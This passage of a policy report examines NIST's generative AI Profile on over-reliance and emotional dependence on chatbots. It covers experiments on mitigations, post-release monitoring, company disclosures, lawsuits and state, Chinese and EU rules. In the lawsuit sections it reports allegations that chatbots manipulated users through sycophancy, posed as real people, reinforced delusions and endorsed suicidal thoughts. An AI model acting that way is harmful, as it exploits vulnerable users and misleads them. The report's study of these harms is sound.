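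But NIST did not tag GV-1.3-001 with human-AI configuration, though it gave the action six other tags, including the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An employee who filtered the tables for human-AI configuration would therefore miss the only action that connects users' psychology to the level of scrutiny. The omission looks like an oversight, since the examples come almost word for word from NIST's definition of the category.

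In MS-4.2-004, NIST suggests recording when people override a system's decisions, which is some of the most useful information an organisation could have about over-reliance and aversion. If nurses never override a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, for example, they are probably relying on it too much. But NIST tagged this action only with information integrity, not human-AI configuration. This omission is harder to explain as a slip than the previous one, because the only question NIST suggests asking about the overrides is whether they are linked to content provenance, meaning where a piece of content came from.

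The Profile also focuses on provenance rather than human oversight under MAP 2.2 of the AI RMF, which is partly about how people will use and oversee a system's output. One of its two actions there is on data sources and the other is on external networks, and neither mentions oversight. MAP 3.5, which is specifically about human oversight, does not appear in the Profile's tables.

This is probably because NIST built the actions around its public working group's four themes, which included content provenance but not how users think and feel. NIST acknowledges that the actions "primarily address these considerations". The themes suit a risk such as deepfakes, where it helps to know who made an image. They are a poor fit for a lonely user or a doctor who has stopped checking the output, because both usually know that the words came from a machine. Even so, nine of the 58 actions deal at least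 partly with the origin of data or content, while only three actions in the whole document name anthropomorphism or entanglement.

NIST did not intend the list to be complete. It tells organisations to apply the AI RMF and its Playbook as well, so MAP 3.5 still applies, and says it may add more subcategories later. But an organisation that uses the Profile alone will get little help with over-reliance, anthropomorphism and emotional entanglement.

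### A chatbot on a patient helpline

Suppose a company runs a telephone helpline where nurses answer patients' questions about symptoms and medicines. It wants to add a chatbot that patients can message at any hour.

The actions would give the company a reasonable list of things to do before the launch. The company would decide which questions the chatbot must refuse, perhaps including any about chest pain or a child's dose (GV-3.2-003). It would explain the chatbot to patients before they use it (GV-5.1-002) and test whether they understand the instructions (MS-2.8-004). Patients and nurses would try a prototype, including in simulated emergencies (MP-3.4-006). This last step could prevent serious harm, because a developer might test whether the chatbot recognises the word "overdose", while a nurse would know that frightened people often describe one without using the word.

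After launch, patients would have a way to complain and seek a remedy (GV-3.2-004), and the company would use their reports to improve the system (MG-3.2-004). Staff would review the chatbot's output "where appropriate", especially on subjects it handles badly (MG-3.2-008). If the chatbot gave dangerous advice, the company would follow an incident plan and look for the cause (MG-4.2-002).

The phrase "where appropriate" leaves the most important decision to the company. Suppose the chatbot answers 1,000 questions a week and gets 30 wrong. If a nurse checks every answer before it goes out and catches 80% of the errors, six reach patients. If she instead reads 50 randomly chosen conversations the next day, all 30 errors reach patients, and she will typically see one or two of them. Both involve human review, and the company could defend either under MG-3.2-008. Checking every answer might be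 too expensive overnight, when patients have the fewest alternatives.

NIST does suggest minimum performance thresholds for approving a system (GV-1.3-002), but it tags that action with confabulation, not human-AI configuration. The company could therefore set a limit on how often the chatbot is wrong (*e* in the earlier calculation) without setting one on how often patients or nurses accept its mistakes (*c*).

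The actions are even less help with a patient who has no medical question. A widow might first ask about her blood pressure tablets, then message every night because she finds the chatbot kind. No tagged action mentions loneliness, frequency of use or dependence, so the company has no instruction to look for her. If it noticed her anyway, it would have to decide whether to let her continue, have a nurse ring her, or make the chatbot less friendly. The company could just as easily miss a patient who distrusts the chatbot and ignores its correct advice to go to hospital, because she might stop using it.

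Some vagueness is reasonable in guidance meant for every industry, since NIST could not set one error limit for both a helpline and a recipe app. But it could have suggested that each organisation set its own limit for accepted errors, as it did for performance.

### Which measures reduce over-reliance?

NIST gives no evidence in the tables that its actions reduce over-reliance. Researchers have tested several more specific measures, with mixed results.

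One measure is to make people think before they see the system's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people who made decisions about the nutritional content of meals, most of them with help from a simulated AI system. Some had to give their own answer before seeing the recommendation. Others had to wait for it or click a button to request it. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing people the recommendation and an explanation straight away.

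But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. A company that judged its system by user satisfaction, which NIST suggests surveying (MS-2.7-003), might abandon the most effective version. Answering first may also make people too attached to their own answer, which could help explain why Schemmer and colleagues' participants switched too rarely.

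The measure makes little sense for the helpline's patients, who write because they don't know the answer. It could work for the nurses, who could rate the urgency of a message before seeing the chatbot's rating and look again if the two differ. If this takes a nurse 30 seconds a message and she handles 120 messages in a shift, it takes an hour of her shift. The check is probably not worth the time for questions about opening times, but it is well worth it for new symptoms.

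A simpler measure is to have the system express uncertainty in its answers. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 404 people, some of whom had help from a fictional AI search engine while answering medical questions. When its answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

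This result complicates the case for removing human-like language from chatbots. "I'm not sure" is more human-like than "It's not clear", but it seems to be a better warning. If a helpline stopped its chatbot from using the first person to discourage anthropomorphism, patients might be slightly more likely to follow bad advice.

How well expressed uncertainty works also depends on whether the system hedges on the answers it gets wrong. Suppose it gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and hedges on 20. If eight of the errors are among those 20, a patient who double-checks only the hedged answers can catch up to eight. If the hedges are random, the same effort will catch about two, and the other 80 answers may look safer than they are. If the system hedged on every answer, she couldn't use the hedges to decide which ones to check.

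Explanations of an AI system's advice can increase over-reliance. In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law school admission questions with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether right or wrong. The experiments on explanation style described earlier found much the same problem with explanations that included examples.

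Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found more encouraging results in 2023. In five experiments, 731 people had to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. Explanations could reduce over-reliance when they made the system's answer easier to check. Reliance also varied with the difficulty of the task and the amount of money at stake. In the earlier formula, a good explanation lowers *k*, the effort of checking. A long paragraph of plausible reasoning may not lower it, because the reader must check the reasoning too.

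For a question about dosage, then, the helpline's chatbot should probably show the relevant sentence from the medicine's official leaflet, with a link to the original, rather than three paragraphs justifying its answer. The software should copy the sentence directly from the leaflet, since a chatbot that writes the quotation itself could invent it.

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues followed their flight simulator work with an experiment, published in 2000, on people working alone or in pairs. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following a wrong instruction) but not errors of omission (missing what the computer failed to flag). That makes sense if training teaches people to question what is on the screen, because when the computer fails to flag a problem, there is nothing on the screen to question. Pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, so adding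 a second nurse to a night shift, for example, might not help either.

The trained physicians in Pakistan still did much worse when given flawed advice. Their trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped without solving the problem.

The largest improvement among the chatbot experiments came from Shaw and Nave's combination of payment and immediate feedback. In most workplaces, nobody knows straight away which answers are wrong, but an employer can create some feedback by planting errors. Airport security software does this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage and then showing the screener whether she spotted them. The helpline could occasionally give a nurse a draft answer with a known mistake, block it from reaching the patient, and tell her afterwards whether she caught the mistake. This would also measure *c* directly. The main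 drawbacks are that the tests take nurses' time and that secret testing can cause resentment, so the company should tell nurses in advance that it plants errors.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people stay careful. Someone who sees "I'm not sure, but" 50 times a day may stop noticing it.

### Which measures reduce dependence?

There is less evidence on emotional dependence, and the most popular measure, reminding users at intervals that a chatbot is not human, may be one of the weakest. Some US states now require companies to do this. The reasoning is that people become attached because they forget they are talking to a chatbot.

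Most users probably don't forget that a chatbot isn't human. The Replika users whom Ciriello and colleagues studied knew that their companion wasn't, and many were attached to it anyway. Linnea Laestadius, who led the study of the Replika forum, and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that compulsory reminders could do harm. People may confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person who could judge or gossip about them, so a reminder could encourage them to confide more. It could also hurt someone who takes comfort from the relationship and is already sad about its limits.

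This argument relies on related research, not a test of reminders. A good test would randomly assign people to a companion with or without reminders for several months, then compare their attachment, distress and contact with others. Until someone runs it, the case for reminders is strongest at the beginning of a conversation, when a person may mistake the chatbot for a human, as a patient might who thinks a nurse is typing. The widow who has used the chatbot for six months doesn't need to be told every night that it isn't human.

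NIST allows for this distinction in MP-5.1-003 by telling organisations to consider the purpose, context, audience and frequency of a disclosure. This is one of the better actions in the category because it treats a disclosure as having a purpose that it may or may not achieve.

Break prompts, which suggest that a user stop for a while, also lack evidence that they reduce dependence. OpenAI added them to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. They may miss many of the people they are meant for. Even the heaviest user in the trial by OpenAI and MIT averaged less than half an hour a day, so a prompt after an hour of continuous use would rarely have appeared. A person who opens an app six times in one night, for ten minutes each time, would not see it either. A limit based on the number of visits, or on use between midnight and 5 a.m., might reach more people in difficulty, though it would also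 interrupt shift workers.

In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI completely for two weeks reduced loneliness only slightly. A message that users can dismiss with one tap will probably reduce it less, at least for people like the participants, who mostly used AI for practical tasks.

Limits for minors have more force because the user cannot dismiss them. But we cannot tell from Character.AI's two-hour limit and later ban for under-18s whether either measure worked, because the company made both changes within weeks, for everyone of that age, with no randomised control group. Researchers reported distress afterwards, which shows that stopping can hurt, but not whether the teenagers were better off six months later. The main randomised trials of chatbots seem to have recruited only adults, so they do not settle the question.

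There is still a reasonable case for limits. Teenagers have less experience of relationships to compare a chatbot with, and a company cannot reasonably expect a 13-year-old to judge the long-term risk. If attachment makes withdrawal painful, a limit should do least harm to those who have not started. A company could close a companion chatbot to new under-18 users at once and give existing ones longer to adjust. Both steps depend on knowing users' ages, and teenagers can lie about theirs or move to a service without age checks.

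The measure with the best evidence is changing how the chatbot behaves, which researchers have tested by randomly assigning people to different versions. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, when the chatbot was relationship-seeking, about four more people in 100 came to want it more while liking it less. If the same difference applied to a service with a million users, making its chatbot less relationship-seeking would prevent this pattern in about 40,000 of them. In the three-week trial of sycophancy by Ibrahim and colleagues, people given a neutral chatbot were a little more satisfied with their social lives than people given a flattering one.

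Changing the model also reaches users who would ignore a reminder, and it doesn't require anyone to identify them first. But the benefits in these trials were modest. Kirk and colleagues found no effect on overall emotional health, so the reason to change the model is to prevent unwanted attachment rather than to make people measurably happier. Companies may also resist the change, because in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, more than half of the people who tried all three versions chose to keep the flattering one.

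Better replies also don't guarantee better outcomes. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations by counting undesirable replies. Finding out whether fewer users became dependent would have required following them over time.

None of the 58 actions directly involves a developer making a model less sycophantic or less likely to pursue a relationship with the user. The closest is MG-3.2-004, on using reports of problematic content to update the system. Those reports will rarely cover flattery, because people seldom report a chatbot for agreeing with them.

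### Monitoring people after release

Most of these effects develop over weeks or months, so an organisation has to look for them after release. NIST returned to this subject in March 2026 with *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4), a report from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The report drew on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 specialists from government, companies and universities.

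Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six kinds: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Human factors monitoring measures how people and systems interact, and they call it understudied. It made up a larger share of the comments at the workshops than of the material in the papers. They suggest this could mean that research has lagged behind practitioners' concerns.

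They list five gaps. Researchers know too little about how people and AI systems influence each other over time and how users behave. Usage records reveal little about what users want or believe. Organisations often don't know who their users are, and they make poor use of the data their systems already collect. NIST's *New Report*, a summary on the agency's website, highlights the first gap.

Participants at the workshops asked how to monitor "dark design patterns" such as sycophancy and anthropomorphization. This goes further than the Profile, where NIST does not mention sycophancy and treats human-like features mainly as something to document. Another participant wanted to record how people change their behaviour as they use a system. On the helpline, that might mean checking whether nurses spend less time on each draft in June than in January.

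Rao and colleagues also describe a practical barrier, which is that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. Such surveys would be particularly bad at finding over-reliance, because a patient who believes a wrong answer has nothing to complain about. They could also miss dependence, since the widow would probably rate the chatbot highly.

Incident reports have a similar weakness. Rao and colleagues cite the question of how to record a harm that is spread across thousands of people and may be unobservable in any one of them. The small drop in social satisfaction in the sycophancy trial was such a harm. Nobody would report it as an incident, and the researchers detected it only because they had a comparison group. A company could create a comparison group by releasing a change in tone to a random half of its users first and surveying both halves some months later,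 with their consent.

Closer monitoring would require more personal information. One workshop participant pointed out that the stakes change if the users are children, doctors or people in elder care. To find out, the helpline might have to ask patients their age and whether they live alone, or have software infer this from their messages. Rao and colleagues describe this tension between privacy and useful detail but do not resolve it. For a medical helpline, a sensible compromise might be to ask a small group of volunteers detailed questions and collect very little from everyone else.

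The guiding question for human factors is whether the system is "transparent to humans and high quality". That is an odd test for this purpose, because a system could pass it while its users slowly stopped checking it. The report has no separate discussion of automation bias or emotional dependence, and it does not recommend methods because its purpose was to collect problems. Its collection of papers also ends in June 2025, before most of the longer trials of chatbots appeared.

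### What large companies say about over-reliance

The Profile is voluntary, so its effect depends on whether companies take the risk seriously. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, October 2026) looked for signs of this in the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies. The sample was the 100 largest by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. The researchers searched 539 documents, including every company's annual report, for statements that acknowledged any of the 24 risks in the MIT repository. A language model classified the passages, and people checked the results.

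Only six of the 100 largest companies acknowledged over-reliance and unsafe use, the category that includes emotional dependence, while 41 acknowledged discrimination and 26 loss of privacy. Among the largest 1,000 companies, an estimated 1.5% acknowledged over-reliance, though the true figure could plausibly be as high as 5.5%.

Companies that build general-purpose AI did somewhat better. Three of the 13 in the top 100 acknowledged over-reliance, while 11 acknowledged discrimination. None of the 21 banks, insurers and other financial companies in the top 100 acknowledged over-reliance, although the experts in the group's earlier survey had rated finance as extremely vulnerable to it. This is surprising, because a finance employee who accepts a wrong figure from a chatbot can lose a great deal of money.

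These numbers measure what companies report publicly, not what they do. A bank might train its staff carefully without mentioning it, or publish a paragraph on over-reliance without changing anything. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some measure against AI risks, but rarely in enough detail to show which risk it addressed. "Human oversight", for example, could be a measure against over-reliance or discrimination. It could also cause over-reliance if other staff are less careful because they assume someone else is checking.

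The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither was publicly listed when the researchers drew it up in December 2025. The study therefore provides little evidence about two of the companies with the most influence over how chatbots behave. It is more informative about businesses that buy AI systems for their employees and customers to use, and many of the Profile's actions would have to take effect in those businesses.

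Saeri and colleagues propose that companies state which AI risks they face and which measures address each one. For over-reliance, a useful statement would also need to show how well the measure works. The helpline company could report that its nurses review every answer about medication and that they caught 150 of the 200 errors it planted last year. A hospital deciding whether to refer its patients there could compare that detection rate with a competitor's, if the planted errors were about equally hard to spot.

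## How have courts, regulators and legislatures taken up these risks?

The Profile is voluntary, but an organisation that ignores it may face a lawsuit or a fine over some of the harms it covers. Families and state governments have sued chatbot makers, at least 15 US states have passed laws on chatbots, and the European Union has a statute that refers to automation bias. But no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by October 25, 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's review of court dockets and attorneys general's websites.

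### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Italy's data protection authority orders Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people |
| June 2023 | A judge in Manhattan sanctions the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* over invented cases |
| May 2024 | Colorado enacts an AI law with a defence for companies that follow the AI RMF |
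| July 12, 2024 | The EU publishes its AI Act, which mentions automation bias |
| **July 26, 2024** | **NIST publishes the final Profile** |
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues the company behind Character.AI |
| May 2025 | A federal judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed |
| August 2025 | The Raine family sues OpenAI |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questions seven companies about companion chatbots |
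| November 2025 | New York's companion law takes effect |
| January 2026 | California's SB 243 takes effect |
| March 2026 | Oregon and Washington enact companion laws |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI, and Garcia's case ends in a settlement |

The final Profile cannot have influenced anything above its own row, although Colorado's legislators did draw on NIST's earlier framework.

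### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet, in a federal court in Florida. Her claims included product liability, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. She alleged that Character Technologies designed the app to manipulate users, and that the app "misrepresents itself as a real person" and as a lover, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. In NIST's terms, she alleged that the design encouraged anthropomorphism and emotional entanglement.

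The defendants replied that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all her claims, and that the app was not a product under product liability law. Google added that it neither made nor distributed the app.

In a ruling signed on May 20, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, but dismissed Alphabet from the case and rejected the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reports that she found none of the alleged conduct outrageous enough for that claim. At this stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

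Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage". She also agreed that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive speech.

On product liability, the judge held that the app is a product to the extent that the claims arise from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Moen notes that she pointed to the alleged lack of age verification and reporting tools.

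That line is easy to draw for a missing age check, but much harder for emotional dependence. If a chatbot tells a teenager every night that it loves him, the harm comes from its words, but it may say them because its developer trained it to seek relationships. Plaintiffs could draw support from the trial by Kirk and colleagues, who made the same model more or less relationship-seeking without writing any of its replies. Warmth can therefore be a setting of the product as well as the content of a message. A defendant could answer that a newspaper's tone is also a design choice, and that the First Amendment still protects it.

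Several commentators think Conway got the speech question wrong. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis "cursory" and argues that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises the ruling. One could reply that a chatbot, unlike a film, adapts to each user and can continue the conversation after he mentions suicide, although a human pen friend's letters also adapt to their reader and are certainly speech.

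Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope". That remains possible, because no court will now decide the case. The parties reported a settlement in principle in January 2026, and the plaintiffs dismissed the suit with prejudice on October 15, so they can't bring it again. Three other family suits against the company ended the same month. The terms of Garcia's settlement are not on the docket. Companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity, so the settlement is not evidence that her allegations were true or false.

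### The suits against OpenAI

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April sued OpenAI in San Francisco (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that ChatGPT was a defective product that failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) identifies this as a strict liability claim. Under strict liability, a plaintiff must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

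OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It attributed any harm to the boy's misuse of ChatGPT and said he had broken its terms of use and bypassed its safeguards. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if that count is right, it doesn't settle whether the product was safe, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give harmful replies in between.

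The defence resembles NIST's puzzling footnote, which groups human-AI configuration under "misuse by humans". But misuse usually defeats a product liability claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. It is easy to foresee that some distressed teenagers will confide in a chatbot that millions of people use.

On February 3, 2026, a California judge coordinated *Raine* with other suits. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports twelve suits in total, with allegations including that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) breaks down the eight cases described in the motion for coordination. Five involve deaths, of people aged 16 to 48. Only two of the eight involve minors, although the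 state laws' strongest protections are for minors.

Most of these suits concern emotional harm, but a few are closer to over-reliance. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor's allegation that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says this led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. If the case goes to trial, the court may have to decide how far a user can reasonably trust such a system, a question section 2.7 leaves open.

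Other plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT contributed to violence against third parties. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit about a man who killed his mother and himself, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. The ruling concerned overlap with state court cases and did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame. In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

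The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the suits as separate but coordinated, with large identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They also allege that it falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", collected children's data without proper consent, and used sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to manipulate users and build dependency. The harms they list include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and damage to critical thinking. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June. No court had ruled in any of these state suits by October 25.

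The states may have an easier case to prove than the families. A family has to show that a chatbot caused one person's death, even though that person may have been lonely or ill before using it and the trials found only small average effects. Under consumer protection law, a state can generally win by proving that a company's statements were likely to mislead people. For example, if OpenAI knew that its safeguards were weaker than it claimed, a state might not need to prove how those safeguards affected any particular user.

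Private plaintiffs filed five more suits that week. One is a proposed class action over children's data. Plaintiffs in three others allege that ChatGPT led a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness to suicide through philosophical conversations and caused psychosis in two other people, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs.

### What the state laws require

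California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, a companion chatbot law, in October 2025. New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, two months before California's, although TechInformed called California the first state to regulate companion chatbots. By late August 2026, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted chatbot laws in 15 states, including several from 2025.

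| Law | In force | Reminder that the chatbot is not human | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | November 5, 2025 | Every three hours, for everyone | Attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | If a reasonable person would be misled; every three hours for known minors | Injured users |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 1, 2027 | If a reasonable person would think it human; every three hours for minors | Private plaintiffs |
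| Washington, HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 | At the start and every three hours; hourly for minors | Attorney general and injured users |

*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) shows clause by clause that the exact wording of the three West Coast states' laws matters a good deal.

**Disclosure.** California's three-hour reminder, like ChatGPT's break prompts, will miss people whose visits are short. Gluck points out that the law is also unclear about how long a pause must be to restart the clock. Washington's notice at the start of each interaction would reach everyone. The state also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks.

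**Crisis protocols.** All four laws require companies to look for signs that a user is considering suicide and to refer that user to help. Washington's protocol must also cover eating disorders. Oregon's must include further steps if the user continues to express such thoughts after a referral, but Gluck notes that the law does not define those steps.

Detection is difficult because few users are in crisis at any given time. Suppose a company has a million weekly users and 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. A system that catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else would flag about 6,300 people, of whom only 1,350 show such signs. These errors are tolerable if the company responds with a helpline number, since an unnecessary referral takes a few seconds of a user's time, but they would be much worse if it called the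 police each time.

Companies must also publish how often they make referrals. That number will be hard to interpret, because it rises both when more users are in distress and when the software gets better at detecting distress.

Oregon requires companies to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Washington restricts "manipulative engagement techniques", which include building romantic bonds and asking a child for gifts or purchases to maintain the relationship, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Washington's is the only enacted law that Gluck and Fryc's tracker marks as covering sycophancy. These rules change how the chatbot behaves, an approach with better experimental support than reminders, although the trials tested adults.

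**Private suits.** California lets users sue if they can show an injury. In Washington, they can recover their actual losses, and a court can increase the award to up to triple that amount, subject to a $25,000 cap, according to Mondaq. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Oregon allows private suits with statutory damages, an amount set by law that plaintiffs can claim without proving the size of their loss. Statutory damages matter most for emotional harm, which is hard to value in money.

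Idaho and Nebraska have similar laws that take effect in July 2027. California went further. Lecher (2026) reported on September 10, in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, that Newsom had signed child protection bills that included limits on chatbot sessions.

### Which chatbots count as companions?

Many people become attached to general-purpose assistants, so a law that covers only apps sold as companions would leave these users out. California's definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features", and sustain a relationship over time. Gluck thinks this may include multipurpose tools such as tutors and assistants. Oregon's narrower definition requires that a system remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and sustain a personal dialogue.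 An assistant that never raises emotional subjects by itself could therefore fall outside Oregon's law, even if users become very attached to it.

The widow who messages the medical helpline's chatbot every night is using a customer service tool. California exempts such tools if they have no other use. Washington does not exempt a tool that both sustains a relationship and produces replies likely to elicit an emotional response. The helpline might therefore be exempt in California but subject to Washington's law because its chatbot is kind and remembers her.

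### Federal action and China's draft rules

Congress had not passed an equivalent law by late 2026. By August, the House had passed the KIDS Act, which includes a three-hour reminder, and Senate committees had approved the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act, according to Gluck and Fryc's tracker. On November 30, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) reported that no federal law specifically required chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it. The advocacy group wants Congress to impose a duty of care, requiring companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors.

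The FTC can already act against deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. It issued the orders under its authority to study an industry, so they did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

China's internet regulator proposed broader duties in December 2025, in draft rules for services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. Companies would have to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and intervene if someone showed signs of addiction or extreme distress. They would have to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and let users leave easily. A human would have to take over the conversation if a user explicitly mentioned suicide. Companies also could not make replacing human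 contact a design goal, and would have to give notice before withdrawing a feature. The final terms may differ.

This approach addresses the problem more directly than the American reminders, because it requires companies to look for dependence in adults as well as children. But companies would have to analyse intimate conversations to do this, and a government could misuse that information.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

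Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the clearest legal treatment of automation bias, which it describes as the possible tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The article applies to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants or that hospitals use to prioritise emergency patients. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system recommends decisions to people.

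The duty improves in one respect on the Profile, which defines automation bias but includes no action that mentions it. However, awareness is a weak remedy, since even the trained physicians in Pakistan did much worse with flawed advice. A provider could use a manual to warn overseers about automation bias without measuring how many errors they catch. Article 26 at least goes beyond a warning by requiring organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

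For certain systems that identify people by face or other biometric features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka and Mosier found that pairs made as many errors as individuals, but their pairs worked together. Two officers who check a photograph independently may do better, provided neither assumes that the other will catch a mistake.

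The duty was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported in May that EU negotiators had reached political agreement on the package of changes. If the final law keeps the proposed dates, the first deadline will fall more than three years after the Act's publication.

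An ordinary chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, so Article 14 would not help someone at home who asks one about a medicine. American courts currently place most of the burden on the user. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* punished the lawyers who filed invented cases, not the company whose chatbot produced them. That is reasonable for professionals who have a duty to check, but much less so for a patient who has no way to check.

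### Objections to the laws

Critics argue that some of these rules violate free speech. No major ruling on a companion chatbot law seems to have tested this argument yet, but disputes over social media offer close parallels. The technology trade group NetChoice sued New York in November 2026 over mandatory warning messages on websites. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, says the requirement would make websites mouthpieces for the state. In February, a federal judge blocked Virginia's limits on children's use of social media after a similar challenge (Bissell, 2026, *Court Hits Pause on Virginia’s Social Media Restrictions for Minors*).

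Other courts have sided with the states. Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice’s Internet Law Win Hits Roadblock* (2026) reports that an appeals court lifted large parts of an order blocking California's law on the design of online services for children. In June, another appeals court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media. Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis's site, attributes that decision to moral panic.

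A rule requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human should be among the easiest to defend, because American courts generally give governments more freedom to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures. California's required warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors is more open to dispute. Rules about what a chatbot may express, such as romantic interest, are the most vulnerable to legal challenge but also the most likely to reduce dependence.

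The second objection concerns privacy. A company can't treat children differently without some idea of which users are children, and checking ages may mean collecting identity documents or analysing conversations. California avoids much of this by applying its rules for minors only when a company knows that a user is a minor, but that gives the company a reason not to find out. Oregon's rules also apply when the company has reason to believe that a user is a minor, so a mention of homework might count. Sensitive data may also end up with a company other than the one that collected it, as happened when Character.AI's chat histories were sold in bankruptcy.

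MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that some states apply certain restrictions to all users so that companies need not verify ages. This works well for a ban on making users feel guilty when they say goodbye, since few adults would miss the practice, but poorly for a ban on romance, because many adults choose a companion for that purpose.

People may also lose support they value. If each violation could lead to a lawsuit, companies may find it cheapest to exclude minors altogether or end any conversation that mentions distress. A 16-year-old with nobody else to confide in could then lose her main source of comfort. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that when safeguards are voluntary, teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer of them. The same could happen under a state law if some services ignored it.

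A law can restrict particular chatbot behaviour without banning chatbots. Oregon's rule on simulated dependence doesn't stop a chatbot from listening to a teenager or suggesting someone she could talk to. Whether companies make that distinction or close her account will depend partly on how much a mistake would cost them.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the industry group TechNet feared SB 243 would stifle innovation, while Common Sense Media and other child safety groups objected to its "industry-friendly exemptions". According to LAist, Newsom did not sign AB 1064, a stricter bill that child advocates preferred.

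### Did these laws come from NIST?

Several legal duties resemble parts of the Profile, but they rarely cover the same ground.

| The Profile's wording | Closest legal duty | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
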